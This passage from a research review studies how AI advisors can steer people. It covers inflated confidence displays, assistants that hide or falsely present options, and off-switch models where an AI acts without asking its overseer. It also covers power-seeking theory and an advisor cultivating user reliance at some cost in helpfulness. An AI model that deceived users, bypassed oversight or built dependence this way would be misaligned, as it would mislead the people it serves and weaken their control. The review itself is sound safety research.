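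The conventional advisor's display was even further off, at 95.5% confidence and 34% accuracy, so the team objective did not create the gap. But the objective gave the advisor no incentive to close it. The simulated doctor accepts advice more readily when the displayed confidence is higher, so displaying an accurate 35% would have led to fewer acceptances and more missed disease. The advisor could instead have displayed an accurate figure and explained that a false alarm was the less serious mistake, but the simulated doctor responds only to the confidence figure. Wolczynski and colleagues did not test the method on real experts.

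In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to any supporting information, such as a model's prediction. For each kind of case, they estimate how much seeing the information lowers people's error rate. If the system may show the information in only a fifth of cases, it should pick the fifth where the error rate falls most, and it should never show information likely to make the decision worse.

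The system can misjudge where information helps, but Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can raise people's error rate. If the system's estimates have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 percentage points and it discloses information in a quarter of cases, people's error rate can be at most √0.25 × 10 = 5 percentage points higher than with no disclosure. In two user studies, letting the system choose when to disclose worked as well as or better than letting participants choose. Participants seemed to follow predictions less when the system supplied them without being asked, which may have reduced the advantage of letting it choose.

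### Three reasons to interfere with what a person sees

An AI assistant can withhold information by staying silent, but it may also be able to remove something from the person's view. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines when an assistant with exactly the person's goals would remove information in this way. In an assistance game, a person and an AI receive the same reward, but the person knows what they want and the AI has to find out. In the partially observable version, each sees only part of the situation.

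An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the person a more informative signal. A signal counts as more informative only if adding noise to it or deleting parts of it could produce the other signal.

If the assistant has no private information and the person plays optimally, the assistant never needs to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose an assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only if the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average across successes and failures. The best assistant therefore turns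 logging on, even though the log exposes its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, which can favour hiding error messages.

An assistant that shares the user's goals can hide options to pass on private information. Suppose a user lists six available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which two are compatible with the user's other programs. If the assistant can edit the list but cannot send a message, its best move is to delete the four incompatible versions. A user who picks at random then succeeds every time, compared with one time in three from the full list.

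This reason disappears if the assistant can tell the user what it knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that when communication is free and unlimited, there is always an optimal solution without interference. They doubt that this resolves the problem in practice, because reading takes time and the two sides may misunderstand each other.

A user who knows the assistant's rule also loses nothing, because they can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible. The assistant has added information if we judge its whole policy rather than the single deletion. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal solution always avoids interference in this broader sense. A user who doesn't know the rule will choose just as well, but will wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable.

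An assistant that shares a user's goals may still hide information to learn what the user wants. For example, a user is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, and cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, but only a little about the processor's brand. Both machines have ordinary processors, so if the assistant described them accurately, the user's choice would reveal only the brand preference. The assistant instead falsely shows one as a graphics machine, sees which one the user picks, and uses that information when it later schedules the user's jobs. At worst, the user gets the less preferred brand this one time.

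Unlike the shortened list, this display is false, and it counts as interference even when we judge the whole policy. The incentive remains even if the assistant can send the user unlimited messages, because the assistant doesn't know the user's preferences. It disappears if the user can communicate them to the assistant. In theory it also disappears if the user plays optimally, for example by picking the first machine to signal a liking for graphics processors, but this requires a code that nobody would adopt naturally. The assistant could ask, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind one that makes so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

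**Guarding against the person's errors.** Here the person sometimes makes mistakes, more often when the options are close in value. In the Boltzmann model of choice, the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected value), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. For example, a user must choose between two settings of a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the right setting and its value. A short summary gives only the right setting, so someone who reads just the summary expects that setting to be worth 4.

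With β = 1, a user who reads the summary picks the right setting 98% of the time. A user who reads the manual does so 99.9% of the time when the right setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The average payoff is higher with the summary (3.93) than with the manual (3.86) because the summary hides from the user that some choices hardly matter. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual.

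Better communication does not remove this reason, since each side could learn from the manual anything the other knows. It disappears only if the person reliably picks the best option. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any finite β, there is some game in which the best assistant must interfere. The assistant also has to know how error-prone the person is. If β is 0.1 in the same example, the manual yields 2.60 and the summary 2.39, so hiding the manual from a very erratic user would make the outcome worse.

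### Hiding some products but not too many

Interference can also destroy information that only the person has. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated shop with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can hide products, and it does best to hide those with the lowest second numbers, counting any number it can't see as 0.5. The person then chooses among the remaining products by their first numbers, following the Boltzmann model.

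For an assistant that sees two of the second numbers, we can calculate the average value of the chosen product exactly at the two extremes of the person's skill:

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the best first number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The assistant should hide four products if the person chooses at random, which amounts to making the choice for them, but only one if the person chooses well. Between these extremes, the simulations, with 30,000 trials per setting, showed that the assistant should hide fewer products the better the person chooses. They also showed that an assistant with no private information should hide nothing, and that one with more private information has reason to hide more.

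The person in this experiment infers nothing from the missing products and cannot ask for the full list. If they could do either, they might benefit from the assistant's knowledge while still using more of their own. A low estimate of the person's competence also justifies taking away almost all of their choice, which leaves them no chance to prove the estimate wrong.

### When a helpful AI stops asking for permission

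An assistant can also bypass the person's decision. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or refuse the action. The person is an overseer, because a refusal stops the AI. If the person is rational and fully informed, and the AI shares the person's goals but is unsure what they are, no option is better for the AI than waiting.

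*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In its main example, an AI has written code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code is of a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code has a payoff of 0.

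| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user on version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would have an average payoff of −1. A user on version 2.0 approves, because the average payoff would be +2. Across the four combinations, the average payoff is 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI asks about modern code but runs legacy code without asking, because users on version 1.0 would refuse legacy code that would have helped them. The user therefore has no say in half of all cases, even though the user is rational and the AI is trying to help.

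Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. They also prove that it never needs to wait if the person knows nothing relevant beyond what the AI knows. When each has relevant information the other lacks, better information can reduce oversight. In a variant with three system versions, letting the user see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the AI then asks about only one of the two types of code instead of asking every time.

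Communication can also lead the AI to wait less often. More messages never lower the best achievable payoff, but in some games the AI waits less when the set of possible messages grows and is still limited. The two sides are in effect choosing the situations in which the action should go ahead. An extra message may let them choose better, but doing so may require the AI to act without asking in some of those situations. If the AI can report everything it has observed, it can again always wait. In the file example, a single message naming the type of code is enough. The user then approves exactly the two good combinations, and the average payoff rises to 2.

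Garber and colleagues find similar effects even when the person infers nothing from the fact that the AI asks. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, which gives the AI a reason to prefer that the person know less.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a case in which the overseer's trust makes asking pointless. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Going ahead would have an average value of −840, compared with +430 if the shelf were sound. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so they would value going ahead at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and approve if asked. Asking would lower the value by 100 without changing the operator's decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the load falls. If both sides understood a question as a warning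 of danger, the operator would stop the robot. The example is somewhat artificial because this robot can only ask or go ahead, and one that could abandon its plan would often avoid the accident.

### What the advisor has to know about the person's goals

All these proofs assume that the advisor is largely right about what the person wants. Wolczynski and colleagues tell the advisor how bad each kind of mistake is, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give it the rewards. In Emmons and colleagues' model, the assistant is less certain of the person's goals, but it knows which goals are possible, how likely each one is and what reward each implies. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this shared starting point as standard in work on assistance games. Garber and colleagues assume that both sides have the same payoffs and know the structure of the game.

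The proofs also assume ideal players. Finding the best joint strategy in these games is computationally intractable in general, so a trained system may miss a useful form of interference or adopt a harmful one.

Garber and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about. Some related work relies less on the AI's understanding of the person's goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when a person with limited time should step in, without trying to infer that person's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the partially observable off-switch game and adds separate safety objectives, including a penalty for first moves that permanently remove later options.

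Mistakes about goals matter more when the AI also controls what the person sees or decides, as a small change to the file example shows. Suppose a failed run of legacy code on version 2.0 gives the user a payoff of −10 instead of −1, and the AI doesn't know this. It still runs legacy code without asking, so the user's average payoff is now (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5. If the AI always asked, a user on version 2.0 would refuse, because approving would give an average payoff of (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5. The refusal would also show the AI that it had the payoffs wrong.

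## Theory: building up reliance as a way of gaining power

An advisor that deals with the same decider many times can gain from increasing the decider's reliance on it, as well as from having its current advice accepted. An acceptance objective rewards reliance directly, and a team objective rewards it as long as the advisor has better judgment than the decider. A convergent instrumental goal is something that would help an agent reach many different goals, as money does for people. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) examines the hypothesis that power is another such goal, so that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents will by default have reasons to gain and keep it. If reliance is a kind of power, the hypothesis also applies to systems that can only talk.

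### Counting the goals that power serves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which pays a reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward one step later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. The power of a state *s* is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

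POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V* is the total discounted reward from the best policy for *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state and gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 on average, so being switched off reduces its power.

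The main theorems don't depend on how likely each reward function is. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose the agent can reach each of two regions only by taking a different action, and the larger region contains a copy of everything the smaller one offers. Then going to the larger region is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as going to the smaller one. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

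We can apply the same measure to advice. Suppose a decider repeatedly chooses among three plans, and the advisor's reward for each plan is a random number between 0 and 1. If the decider ignores the advisor, the advisor gets 1/2 on average. If the decider always follows the advice, the advisor can recommend its best plan every time and gets 3/4 on average. If the decider follows the advice with probability ε, the advisor gets 1/2 + ε/4 on average, so its power rises linearly with reliance even though it never acts itself.

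### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such results show much less than people think. Power could be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and many agents could pursue it without going so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for existential risk works only if the agents lack such scruples.

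Thorstad also objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to taking power from people. Turner and colleagues offer that step only as a conjecture and acknowledge they have no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers others. Their theorems also assume optimal policies, which trained systems rarely reach in complicated environments.

Another objection is that the number of states an agent can reach may be a poor guide to its behaviour. If designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave, the theorem implies that most reward functions would favour going there. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless. The objection holds if a capable agent would instead see that Dreamland is much like being switched off.

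Thorstad's most important objection for advisors concerns the shuffling of reward functions. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a mathematical counterpart who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have turned out to be a robber. Likewise, we can learn little about the goals that a particular training process produces by counting shuffled reward functions. This objection is strong against predictions about an advisor with unknown goals, but weaker when we know that the developer rewarded acceptance or approval, because we can then work out directly whether reliance raises that reward.

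Developers could also try to train the tendency away. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that power-seeking often earns reward because it produces useful results, so penalising the cases people notice could favour subtler ones. Building up reliance would be hard to notice because each message can look helpful.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original argument. Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. The agent has more power in one situation than in another if the first situation's set contains everything in the second's and more. Tarsney proves that if all we know about an agent's goals is that it isn't indifferent to everything, it is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set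 extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some sacrifice or risk to get it.

Gains in reliance that require no sacrifice meet even this stricter condition in simple cases. Suppose the decider, left alone, picks each of three plans with some positive probability. At 40% reliance, the advisor can bring about any lottery over the plans that it could at 20%, by sometimes recommending what the decider would have done anyway. It can also push the probabilities further towards any plan. An advisor with almost any preference among the plans would therefore prefer higher reliance if it required no sacrifice.

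Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict how agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose one decider lets the advisor rule out one of three plans and then picks at random between the other two. Another decider picks the advisor's favourite plan 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. An advisor that only wants to avoid one bad plan always succeeds with the first decider, but only 80% of the time with the second. An advisor that only wants one particular plan succeeds 50% of the time with the first and 60% with the second, so neither decider offers more power in a sense that predicts which one an advisor will choose.

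Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is strongest where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and weak where it has many rivals and seeking power is risky. Both conditions can apply to an advisor, which may have almost complete control over one trusting user's decisions and none over anyone else's.

An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing anything. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all of them would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Similarly, a decider who habitually defers to an advisor may have lost nothing, as long as they can stop deferring when it matters.

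### Earlier models of systems that change their users

Machine-learning researchers had already modelled systems that gain by changing the people they serve. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own later inputs. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning its users' tastes better or by changing who visits and what they like. In their simulation, showing a topic raises users' interest in it, and users who like the top article come back more often. When an outer training loop repeatedly copied the most accurate recommenders, accuracy improved sooner and the user base changed more. A single type of user typically came to dominate within a few hundred steps. Some change in users is built into the simulation, so the finding is that the outer loop increased it.

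Like reliance, loyalty is something a system can build up now and benefit from later. Krueger and colleagues isolated this kind of investment in a game that a program plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses the program half a point in the current round and earns it one point in the next. A program that maximizes only its current-round score should never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way mostly didn't. With the outer loop added, they often cooperated. Three out of five programs trained with Q-learning, another common method, also often cooperated, even though they had no outer loop and gave future rewards no weight. These programs tended to repeat their previous action, so they credited cooperation with points that cooperating in the previous round had earned.

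Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among parallel copies of the environment, so that a learner that made an investment in one copy had moved to another before it produced a benefit. This "context swapping" reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in the simple tests, but did not work well in the news simulation.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model changes in how a person judges the system. The person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the judgement, and the system's actions can change that state. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100 every time. If the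 AI is rewarded according to Bob's current rating, converting him gives it more reward overall whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for settings with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the planning horizon is long enough. A shorter horizon doesn't always help. For example, a recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, which wins attention immediately but loses trust later. A recommender that looks further ahead avoids it.

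The result also depends on which of the person's judgements counts. If the AI's reward is the rating Bob gives at the end, converting him increases that reward even over a single step. If its reward is the rating he would have given at the start, the AI can lock him into views he would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence the person may not want or is so cautious that, in many settings, the AI's only option is to do nothing.

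### Reliance as a state that messages can change

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, holds the person's preferences fixed and lets only their reliance change. The paper is about a system that can give advice but can't act, and asks whether the decider stays in control over a long relationship. Let εₜ be the share of the decider's behaviour that follows the advice in round *t*. If *x*ₜ is the current situation and *m*ₜ is the advisor's message, the next situation is a random draw from a mixture:

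*x*ₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) · *T*₀(· | *x*ₜ) + εₜ · *D*(· | *x*ₜ, *m*ₜ).

*T*₀ gives the probabilities of what happens next when deciders do what they would have done anyway. *D* gives the probabilities when they do what the message says. Reliance itself changes according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(*m*ₜ)(1 − εₜ).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η(*m*ₜ) is how strongly the message builds it. Engaging or flattering messages have a high η. The factor 1 − εₜ is the room left for growth, so the same message adds less when reliance is high. For example, if reliance is 40%, δ is 0 and η is 0.01, reliance rises to 40.6%. If instead δ is 5% and η is 0, reliance falls from 40% to 38%. When every message builds reliance at the same rate η, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), which is 100% if reliance never fades.

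Oberman measures the decider's power by what they can secure whatever the advisor says. For a decider with utility function *u*, this is

*W*ᵤ(*x*, ε) = max over π of min over σ of *V*ᵤ(π, σ; *x*, ε).

The decider chooses a plan π for the rounds in which they don't follow the advice. The advisor then chooses the messages σ that are worst for the decider, with reliance fixed at its current level. *V*ᵤ is the resulting discounted utility. This treats the advisor's ability to do harm as a loss of the decider's power, even if the advisor never uses it. Oberman takes the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will.

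The advisor's power is how far it can move events from the course they would take without it:

Dev(*x*, ε) = sup over σ of TV(*f*(σ, ε), *f*₀).

*f*(σ, ε) is how often each combination of situation and action occurs when the advisor uses σ, with later rounds counting for less. *f*₀ is the same frequency without an advisor. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. Unlike Turner and colleagues' measure, neither definition averages over possible goals, and Oberman chose them partly to avoid the objections of Thorstad and Tarsney.

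### Why more reliance lowers what the decider can secure

Oberman proves that *W*ᵤ never rises when reliance rises. The proof assumes that advice can "echo" the decider, meaning that for anything the decider could do, some message, or random mix of messages, recommends it and produces the same result.

Increasing reliance can lower the decider's guarantee or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Suppose reliance goes up from 20% to 40%. In each round, the advisor could toss a coin to choose between sending the message it would have sent at 20% and recommending what the decider already planned to do. Its old messages would then determine 20% of behaviour and the decider's own plan the other 80%, as before. An advisor at 40% can therefore do everything it could do at 20%, including whatever would hurt the decider most.

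The echo assumption is realistic for a language model, which can recommend almost anything. Without this assumption, more reliance can weaken the advisor. For example, an advisor that wants the decider to do A but can only say "do B" is better off when the decider ignores it.

In Oberman's smallest example, a decider chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, the decider always picks the hard task. With an advisor that could recommend the easy one, the decider can guarantee only 1 − ε per round, where ε is its level of reliance, so at 47% reliance the guarantee is 0.53. If the advisor always recommends the hard task, the decider still gets 1 every round, but the guarantee remains 0.53. Oberman counts this as lost control because the decider could not resist if the advisor changed its behaviour.

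That conclusion depends on how the model treats deference. The pizza eaters in Tarsney's example could presumably object to anchovies, but Oberman's decider can't choose to stop following the advice in a particular round. The decider chooses only what to do in the rounds when they don't follow it. The model therefore fits unthinking habit, such as following a route turn by turn, better than deliberate delegation that the decider can withdraw.

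### When cultivation pays

Cultivation means giving up some immediate approval to raise later reliance. Oberman models this choice by giving the advisor two kinds of message. The helpful answer earns the highest approval, *q*, but does not build reliance. The cultivating message is slightly less useful and earns *q* − *c*, but builds reliance at rate η. In both cases, the decider's existing reliance adds a bonus of αε, because Oberman assumes that people who already defer question the answer less and rate it more highly. Firms face a similar choice when customers find it hard to switch suppliers, and may charge little at first to win customers they can charge more later.

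Suppose α = 1, *c* = 0.1 and η = 0.01, reliance starts at zero, and it never fades. One cultivating message at reliance ε raises reliance by η(1 − ε). This adds αη(1 − ε) to approval in every later round. Later rounds have a combined weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), so cultivation pays when

αη(1 − ε) · γ/(1 − γ) > *c*.

At zero reliance, this requires γ/(1 − γ) to exceed 10, so the discount factor γ must be above 10/11, or about 0.909. Below that, the optimal advisor only answers. With a fading rate δ, the threshold for γ becomes *c*/(αη + *c*(1 − δ)).

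At γ = 0.95, later rounds have a combined weight of 19, so the first cultivating message adds 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 of later approval for an immediate loss of 0.1. As reliance ε grows, there is less room to raise it, and the gain shrinks to 0.19(1 − ε). The gain equals the loss when 1 − ε = 0.526, at a reliance of about 0.47. Each cultivating message leaves 99% of the remaining room, so 1 − ε is 0.99ⁿ after n messages and first falls below 0.526 at n = 64. The optimal advisor therefore cultivates for 64 rounds and then only answers.

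The advisor does all its cultivating at the start. Because reliance doesn't fade, a cultivating message adds the same amount to it whether sent now or later, so as long as cultivating is still worthwhile, delaying it only postpones the benefit. After 11 such messages, reliance has passed 10% and the bonus outweighs the loss in quality. From then on, the decider rates even a cultivating message more highly than they rated a fully helpful answer at the start. To someone who saw only the ratings, the advisor would seem to get slightly worse and then keep improving.

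If a fully helpful answer earns *q* = 1, this policy raises the advisor's total discounted approval by about 6% over always answering. The decider's guarantee in the smallest example falls by 47%. A more patient advisor (γ = 0.99) goes further, cultivating for 229 rounds and reaching a reliance of 0.90. Oberman built the model mainly to test safeguards, including one-time checks, caps on influence and periodic resets of the relationship.

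### How much depends on the assumptions

Oberman chose these numbers to illustrate the theorem, not as estimates of how real users behave. The formulas show how sensitive the outcome is:

| Change to the example | γ above which cultivation pays | Rounds of cultivation at γ = 0.95 | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 64 | 0.47 |
| Loss of approval halved to 0.05 | 0.833 | 133 | 0.74 |
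| Growth rate doubled to 0.02 | 0.833 | 67 | 0.74 |
| Loss of approval doubled to 0.2 | 0.952 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus from reliance halved to 0.5 | 0.952 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliance fades by 5% a round | 0.952 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last three changes is enough on its own to stop cultivation completely. It is also unclear how long 64 rounds is, since a round could be a single message or a whole day's use. The model shows that an incentive to cultivate can exist and what it depends on, but not whether any deployed advisor is above the threshold.

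The bonus αε matters most, and Oberman simply assumes it. Without the bonus, no amount of patience makes cultivation worthwhile. Data from deployed systems would be needed to test whether people who defer actually give higher ratings. They could conceivably give lower ones, since someone who relies heavily on an advisor has more to lose when it is wrong.

An acceptance objective doesn't need this assumption. If the advisor earns 1 whenever the decider follows its advice, its expected reward in a round is ε, so α = 1 by definition. For a team objective, α depends on how good the advice is. An advisor that is right in 80% of disagreements raises joint accuracy by 0.6 points for each extra point of acceptance, as in the earlier example of the inflated display, so α = 0.6. With the other numbers unchanged, it would cultivate reliance for 14 rounds and stop at a reliance of 0.13. If it were right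 in only 75% of disagreements, it would not cultivate reliance at all. A team objective therefore weakens the incentive to cultivate reliance but doesn't always remove it. When the incentive remains, the extra reliance does improve decisions.

The model also leaves out the most obvious reason to rely on an advisor, which is that its advice has been good. Oberman introduces reliance with the example of someone who stops checking driving directions because they are usually right. Yet in the choice between answering and cultivating, a helpful answer builds no reliance. If it built reliance even half as fast as a cultivating message, cultivation would no longer be worthwhile at γ = 0.95, because the advisor could gain much of the same reliance without losing any approval. Bad advice has no effect on reliance in the model either. Oberman defends leaving quality out as a worst-case assumption,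 but that suits a guarantee about what the decider can secure better than it suits a prediction of what advisors will do.

The model also assumes that when the decider doesn't follow the advice, what they do instead can't depend on the message. This rules out a driver who hears an unexpected recommendation, infers that there might be traffic ahead, and finds a third route. Oberman shows that a decider who uses the message this way can secure at least as much as one who doesn't, and that the two can secure the same amount at 0% and 100% reliance. Nobody has proved that, between those extremes, the amount a decider who uses the message can secure keeps falling as reliance rises.

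The discount factor is harder to control in practice than in the model. Training an advisor on single answers, with no weight on later rounds, may not keep it below the threshold. In Krueger and colleagues' game, programs that gave the future no weight sometimes learned to invest in it anyway. Similarly, a company that chooses between versions of an advisor by users' ratings after several months could select for cultivation, even if no version planned ahead.

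Whether building up reliance amounts to seeking power depends on what the advisor gains from influence. In the choice between answering and cultivating, the advisor earns approval because the decider relies on it, and it would earn just as much if it never steered a decision. By Oberman's definition it does have power over the decider, but that power is a by-product of collecting approval. Reliance is an instrumental goal in the full sense only for an advisor whose reward depends on what the decider does, such as one that earns a commission on a particular treatment. That advisor must get the decider to listen before its recommendations can earn it anything.

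## Experiments with people: changing displayed confidence and explanations

Theory can show when an advisor gains by changing what the decider sees, but not how much the change influences real people, who seldom know the rule the advisor follows. Researchers have tested this by changing the confidence figure or explanation shown with a recommendation while keeping the recommendation the same. They have also given chatbots a hidden goal and had them talk to people who believed they were getting ordinary help.

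### Showing more confidence than the advice deserves

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether people decide better when an advisor overstates its confidence. They used four tasks, each with 32 questions that had two possible answers: dating a painting, naming the US city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in a Reddit comment, and judging someone's income from census data. Participants answered by moving a pointer on a scale with one answer at each end, so its position also showed how confident they were. They then saw the advice as a marker on the scale and could move their pointer. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. Its displayed confidence was roughly calibrated, with an average error of about 7 percentage points.

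In a first round, with 49 to 79 people per task, participants changed their response after 35% to 56% of the recommendations. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore modelled advice-taking in two stages. The activation stage predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and the integration stage predicts how far they will move it if they do. Each stage is a small neural network that uses 12 facts about the case and the person, such as their initial confidence, the displayed confidence and whether the two answers agree. Given one case where someone moved the pointer and one where someone didn't, the activation stage distinguished them correctly more than 81% of the time, even for people who were not in its training data.

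They then used this model of the decider to search for the display that would produce the most accurate final answers. Let *A* be the advice's confidence in log-odds, where 0 means 50%, a positive number favours one answer and a negative number favours the other. The new display shows

*g*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(*A*)(α|*A*| + β))).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence equals the original. A higher α stretches differences in confidence, and a higher β raises the confidence shown for every recommendation. The sign of *A* stays the same, so the recommendation never changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a 60% recommendation appears as 80%, an 80% one appears as 92%, and nothing appears below 73%. The search produced a large β, which Vodrahalli and colleagues interpret as a sign that advice below a certain confidence is of little use to people.

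For the main test, they recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and randomly gave each person the original or the inflated display. The inflated display improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks, with larger gains for paintings and cities than for sarcasm and income. They then showed the same displays to new participants in the UK. The inflated display raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. In the US data, only the gain in people's confidence in the correct answer was statistically significant. The gain in accuracy was significant once they added the UK data.

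### Why the gains differed between tasks

As in the earlier example of the inflated display, accuracy can rise without people becoming better at telling good advice from bad. The gain is then the rise in acceptance multiplied by the advisor's lead in accuracy over the person. The table applies this to the accuracy figures from the first round, when everyone saw the original display:

| Task | People alone | Advice | People with advice | Gain from 10 more points of acceptance |
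|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% | 2.6 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% | 1.7 points |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% | 0.8 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% | 0.5 points |

In every task, people would have done better by always copying the advice. The same rise in acceptance is worth about five times as much for paintings as for sarcasm, which fits the pattern Vodrahalli and colleagues found. If the advisor were less accurate than the person, the last column would be negative. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test that case and name this as a limitation.

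The gain on paintings may also have been large because the inflated display partly corrected an accuracy figure that was too low. According to the paper, participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate, but it was right 90% of the time for paintings and almost 88% of the time for cities.

A follow-up experiment with 100 people suggests that the original confidence figures were of little use in the painting task. Besides the original and inflated displays, it included two that showed the same confidence for every recommendation, either moderate or close to certain, and so gave no information about which recommendations were more reliable. Accuracy improved at least as much with these two as with the original display. It rose from 69.0% to 79.2% with the original display, from 69.9% to 82.7% with the inflated one, from 63.2% to 79.8% with constant moderate confidence, and from 70.3%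 to 81.5% with constant near-certainty.

These groups had only 23 to 28 members each, and their accuracy before any advice differed by up to 7 points. Inflation adds 2.6 points to the improvement on the raw figures and 9.5 points when Vodrahalli and colleagues adjust for people's initial answers, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Participants never learned during the experiment whether particular answers were right, so they could not discover that the display exaggerated the AI's confidence. A decider who sees outcomes might learn to discount the display, as the rational decider in the theory would. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user" and describe the methods as "not currently suitable for practical use".

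They also calculate that the best display sometimes understates confidence. Suppose people compare the advisor's displayed confidence with their own and follow whichever is higher, and some of them underrate their own judgement. With a calibrated display, they would follow the advice too often, so an advisor with a team objective should display lower confidence, while one with an acceptance objective would have no reason to. Unlike the REV-AI tests, which used simulated experts, this work shows that a model of acceptance can be accurate enough to influence real people.

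### Rewriting the reasons

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied a similar method to explanations. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. They saw an AI's prediction, which was right in 62% to 86% of cases depending on the task. They also saw an explanation that scored how strongly each feature of the case pointed towards one answer or the other. LIME and SHAP, two standard methods, normally produce these scores from the AI model.

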